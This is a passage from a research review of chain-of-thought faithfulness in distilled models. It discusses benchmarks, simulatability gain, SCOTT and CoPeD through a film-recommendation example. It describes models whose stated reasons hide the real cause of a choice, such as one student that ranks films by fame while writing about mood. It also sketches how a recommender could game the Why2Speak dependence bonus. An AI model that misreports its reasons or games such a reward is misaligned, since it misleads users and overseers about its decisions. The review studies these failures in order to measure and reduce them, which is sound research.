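| Insert a mistake | 40 | 46 | 52 | 41 |
| Force an early answer | 42 | 42 | 31 | 49 |
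| Ask another model to judge the trace | 67 | 62 | 59 | 60 |

Inserting a mistake worked best in mathematics, where later steps usually depend on earlier ones. In the other subjects, the altered step was often not needed for the answer. Traces about film preferences are probably more like the traces in those subjects, since they tend to list several loosely connected reasons.

The judging model's lead is less impressive than it looks, because the experts labelled the traces by reading them, as the judging model does. Both can miss a fluent trace that had nothing to do with the answer. The methods that alter a trace might catch one, but the benchmark would then count it as a false alarm. FaithCoT-Bench is a good test of finding visibly broken reasoning, but its experts would probably label the fame-sorting student's tidy sentences about mood as faithful.

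### Predicting the next choice

A rationale should also help people to predict what the student will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a measurement:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a slightly different question, with at most two details changed.
3. Another model sees the first answer, but not the explanation, and predicts the answer to the second question.
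4. It predicts again after reading the explanation.
5. The first model answers the second question, which shows which predictions were right.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 76% with it, the normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is 0.06/0.30, or 20%. Across 18 models and questions about topics such as heart disease and income, NSG ranged from 11% to 36.5%. The explanations therefore contained information about how the models decide, which qualifies the more pessimistic results on hints.

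The smallest models did worse. For Qwen3-0.6B, 15.1% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the second answer wrong after reading them, compared with 7.4% for the 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. Large models also gave misleading explanations. In one imagined case, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men, contrary to that principle.

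For Mara, the experimenter could change the release year of *Ex Machina* in the input from 2014 to 1994. A reader who believes the rationale about quietness would expect the film's rank to stay the same, so a drop would show that the rationale left out something important. The experimenter might need an invented film, however, because the student model has already learned when *Ex Machina* came out.

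Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations helped more than other models' explanations of the same answer, even when those models were stronger. The same comparison would be useful for a distilled student and its teacher. If the teacher's rationale for a ranking predicted the student's next choices as well as the student's own rationale did, the student's rationale would contain no special information about the student.

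A reader can correctly predict the student's choices from its stated reason even when that reason isn't the cause. If the quiet films in the test are also the famous ones, a reader who believes the student chooses by mood will correctly predict its choices even if it sorts by fame. Asking for an explanation may also change the choice being studied. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites evidence that such requests can reduce a model's accuracy, and argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit models' explanations of themselves.

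### SCOTT: training a student to follow its rationale

These tests can also guide training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at this in *SCOTT*. They first read 100 rationales that GPT-3 had written for yes-or-no questions, and found that 42% added no information to the question and 37% did not justify the answer. One rationale for why a Bengal cat can't survive on pancakes only restated that it can't. Training on such text does little to teach a student model to connect its rationale with its answer.

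Their first remedy, contrastive decoding, changes how the teacher picks words. The teacher, a model with 20 billion parameters, is given the right answer a* and computes each token's probability. It then repeats the calculation with a wrong answer a′, or none, and works out

G(t) = log [P(t | q, a*) / P(t | q, a′)]

Here q is the question, and both probabilities also depend on the rationale so far. The teacher picks the token with the highest P(t | q, a*) + G(t). Suppose the next word in a rationale for *Ex Machina* could be "good", with a probability of 0.20, or "quiet", with a probability of 0.10. If the answer were *Battleship*, the probability of "good" would still be 0.20, but that of "quiet" would be only 0.01. Then G is 0 for "good" and 2.3 for "quiet", so the teacher picks "quiet".

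Human readers judged that 63% of rationales supported the answer, up from 48%. However, these rationales are deliberately conditioned on a supplied answer, and contrastive decoding ties them even more closely to it.

The second remedy, counterfactual training, changes what the student learns. The teacher also argues for a wrong answer, and the student trains to give that wrong answer after reading the argument:

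L_cf = −log P(a′ | q, r′)

where r′ is the argument for a′. For Mara, one example would contain a trace about quiet films that ends in *Ex Machina*, and another a trace about loud films that ends in *Battleship*. Her history is the same in both, so a student that ignores the trace can't get both right. Xu and colleagues' pairs work on the same principle, but they vary the evidence and SCOTT varies the rationale.

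The students had 3 billion parameters. These are the results on CSQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question. The third column shows how many points the rationale added to another model's accuracy in predicting the student's answer. The last shows how many points of accuracy the student lost when the researchers replaced half the tokens in its rationale at random:

| Training text | Accuracy | Help in predicting | Loss when damaged |
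|---|---|---|---|
| Rationales by people | 75.7% | 8.7 | 1.1 |
| Teacher's ordinary rationales | 75.2% | 10.6 | 12.3 |
| Contrastive decoding | 75.3% | 16.0 | 21.3 |
| Ordinary, with counterfactual training | 75.0% | 15.2 | 54.4 |
| Both remedies | 75.4% | 17.9 | 61.0 |

The student trained on human-written rationales was the most accurate, but its answers barely depended on the rationales it generated. Counterfactual training made the students' answers depend much more on their rationales, with almost no loss of accuracy on this test.

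The 61-point loss in the last column takes the best student to about 14%, below the 20% that guessing would give, so the random tokens may have broken the student's output as well as removing its reasons. The prediction scores have a different weakness. They use a rationale for the same question, which makes prediction easy if the rationale gives away the answer. Mayne and colleagues avoid this by asking about a new case.

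Larger students were more accurate but less dependent on their rationales, presumably because they could answer more questions directly. SCOTT increased this dependence at all three sizes tested, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. It also made correcting the rationales somewhat more effective. On a set of true-or-false claims, replacing the student's rationales with the teacher's raised accuracy by 15.2 points after ordinary distillation and by 20.1 points with both remedies. The teacher had been given the right answers when it wrote those replacements, so Mara's corrections would help less.

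### CoPeD: correcting faulty rationales

A student can also write a good rationale and then give an answer that contradicts it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) includes one example in which a student trained with ordinary distillation was asked whether a fuchsia dog leash was turquoise. The student wrote that the leash was fuchsia but answered "yes".

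The CoPeD method trains the student on two tasks. In one, the student writes a correct rationale, a note that the rationale is right, and the answer. In the other, it reads a faulty rationale with a note that it is wrong, and writes a correct one. A rationale counts as correct if the teacher's answer was right, which is the usual outcome filter.

Because that filter lets bad reasoning through, CoPeD also gives each training example a weight, which grows as this quantity shrinks:

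L_r + L_a + |L_r − L_a|

L_r and L_a are the student's losses on the rationale and the answer. The expression equals twice the larger loss, so an example counts for less if either part is hard for the student to predict. Xie and colleagues treat this value as a sign of how well the rationale supports the answer. But if the student can guess the film from Mara's history, L_a will be low whether or not the rationale supports the answer.

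With ChatGPT as the teacher, a 7-billion-parameter Llama student scored 58.5% on 27 reasoning tasks after ordinary distillation and 69.8% with CoPeD. Mistral, a stronger student, improved less, from 72.5% to 75.2%. In the same comparison, SCOTT scored only 43.1% with Llama and 31.9% with Mistral, so its small loss of accuracy may not hold for other models and tasks.

The reported gain in faithfulness, from 74.2% to 81.2%, is based on a much weaker definition of the term. Xie and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 whether the student's answer could be derived from its rationale. This test would catch the dog-leash mistake, but it would rate the fame-sorting student as fully faithful, because its sentences about mood fit its choices.

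CoPeD's students were also almost unable to correct their own rationales. Letting them label their rationales as right or wrong, and rewrite the wrong ones, did not significantly change their accuracy. When the researchers picked out the rationales behind wrong answers and told the student to correct them, 15% to 30% of those answers became right, but in use nobody would know which rationales to pick out.

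### What a stronger link can't fix

Each of the three training methods strengthens a different link. Training on paired documents makes the answer depend on the evidence, but it doesn't require the student to report which evidence mattered. SCOTT makes the answer follow the rationale, but the rationale may misrepresent the evidence. CoPeD improves the rationale and its agreement with the answer, but a student could still reach the answer without using the rationale, because no part of the loss trains it to change its answer when the rationale changes.

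A student can depend on its rationale and still leave out the real cause of its choice. Suppose the fame of *Interstellar* leads the student to open its trace with praise for the film's ideas, and that praise leads it to rank the film first. Altering the trace would change the ranking, so the student would pass a test of whether it depends on the trace, even though the trace never mentions fame. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports this pattern in students distilled from DeepSeek-R1. These students made the most active use of their written reasoning but were not necessarily more faithful, because the reasoning changed their answers while omitting the real reasons.

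Rewarding dependence directly has a similar weakness. Why2Speak gives a correct decision a 30% bonus if finishing the reasoning changes the decision the model would have made halfway through. A recommender could get this bonus by favouring *Battleship* in the first half of every trace and switching to another option in the second.

A student's decision can depend on a rationale that isn't true of Mara. If she chooses by length, a student that follows "she likes quiet films" will wrongly recommend *Solaris*, and one that ignored the sentence might have done better. Checking whether a rationale is true requires facts about the person. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) splits a model's response into separate claims about the user and compares each with what the model was told and with the user's actual attributes. That works when an experimenter already knows those attributes, but experimenters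 rarely know a real viewer's reasons. Asking viewers whether they find a rationale convincing won't show whether it is true, since explanations can persuade people even when they aren't factual, according to research cited in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026).

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have altered the rationales of a distilled recommender, preference summariser or judge and checked whether its decisions change. The closest work covers parts of the problem. Zhou and colleagues edited summaries but used an untrained model, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues reversed preferences in models that write no rationales. *RobustExplain* (2026) changes the record of a user's behaviour, but it measures whether the explanations stay stable, which a student model could achieve by giving every user the same explanation.

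*RewardExplainer* (2026) comes closer, testing explanations of why a reward model preferred one reply to another. It adds the feature cited in the explanation to the losing reply, removes it from the winning one and rescores both with the reward model. A developer could do the same with invented films. If the student's rationale cites a film's quietness, adding car chases to its description should lower its rank, and describing a rival as quieter should raise the rival's rank. The edits would have to keep length, year and fame the same.

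*From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026) also proposes, for recommenders, running the test first and writing the explanation afterwards. A program looks for a small change to Mara's history that alters the recommendation, and a language model puts the result into words. If removing *Her* pushes *Ex Machina* out of first place, the explanation can truthfully state that Mara's rating of *Her* made the difference, but it still can't explain why she liked *Her*.
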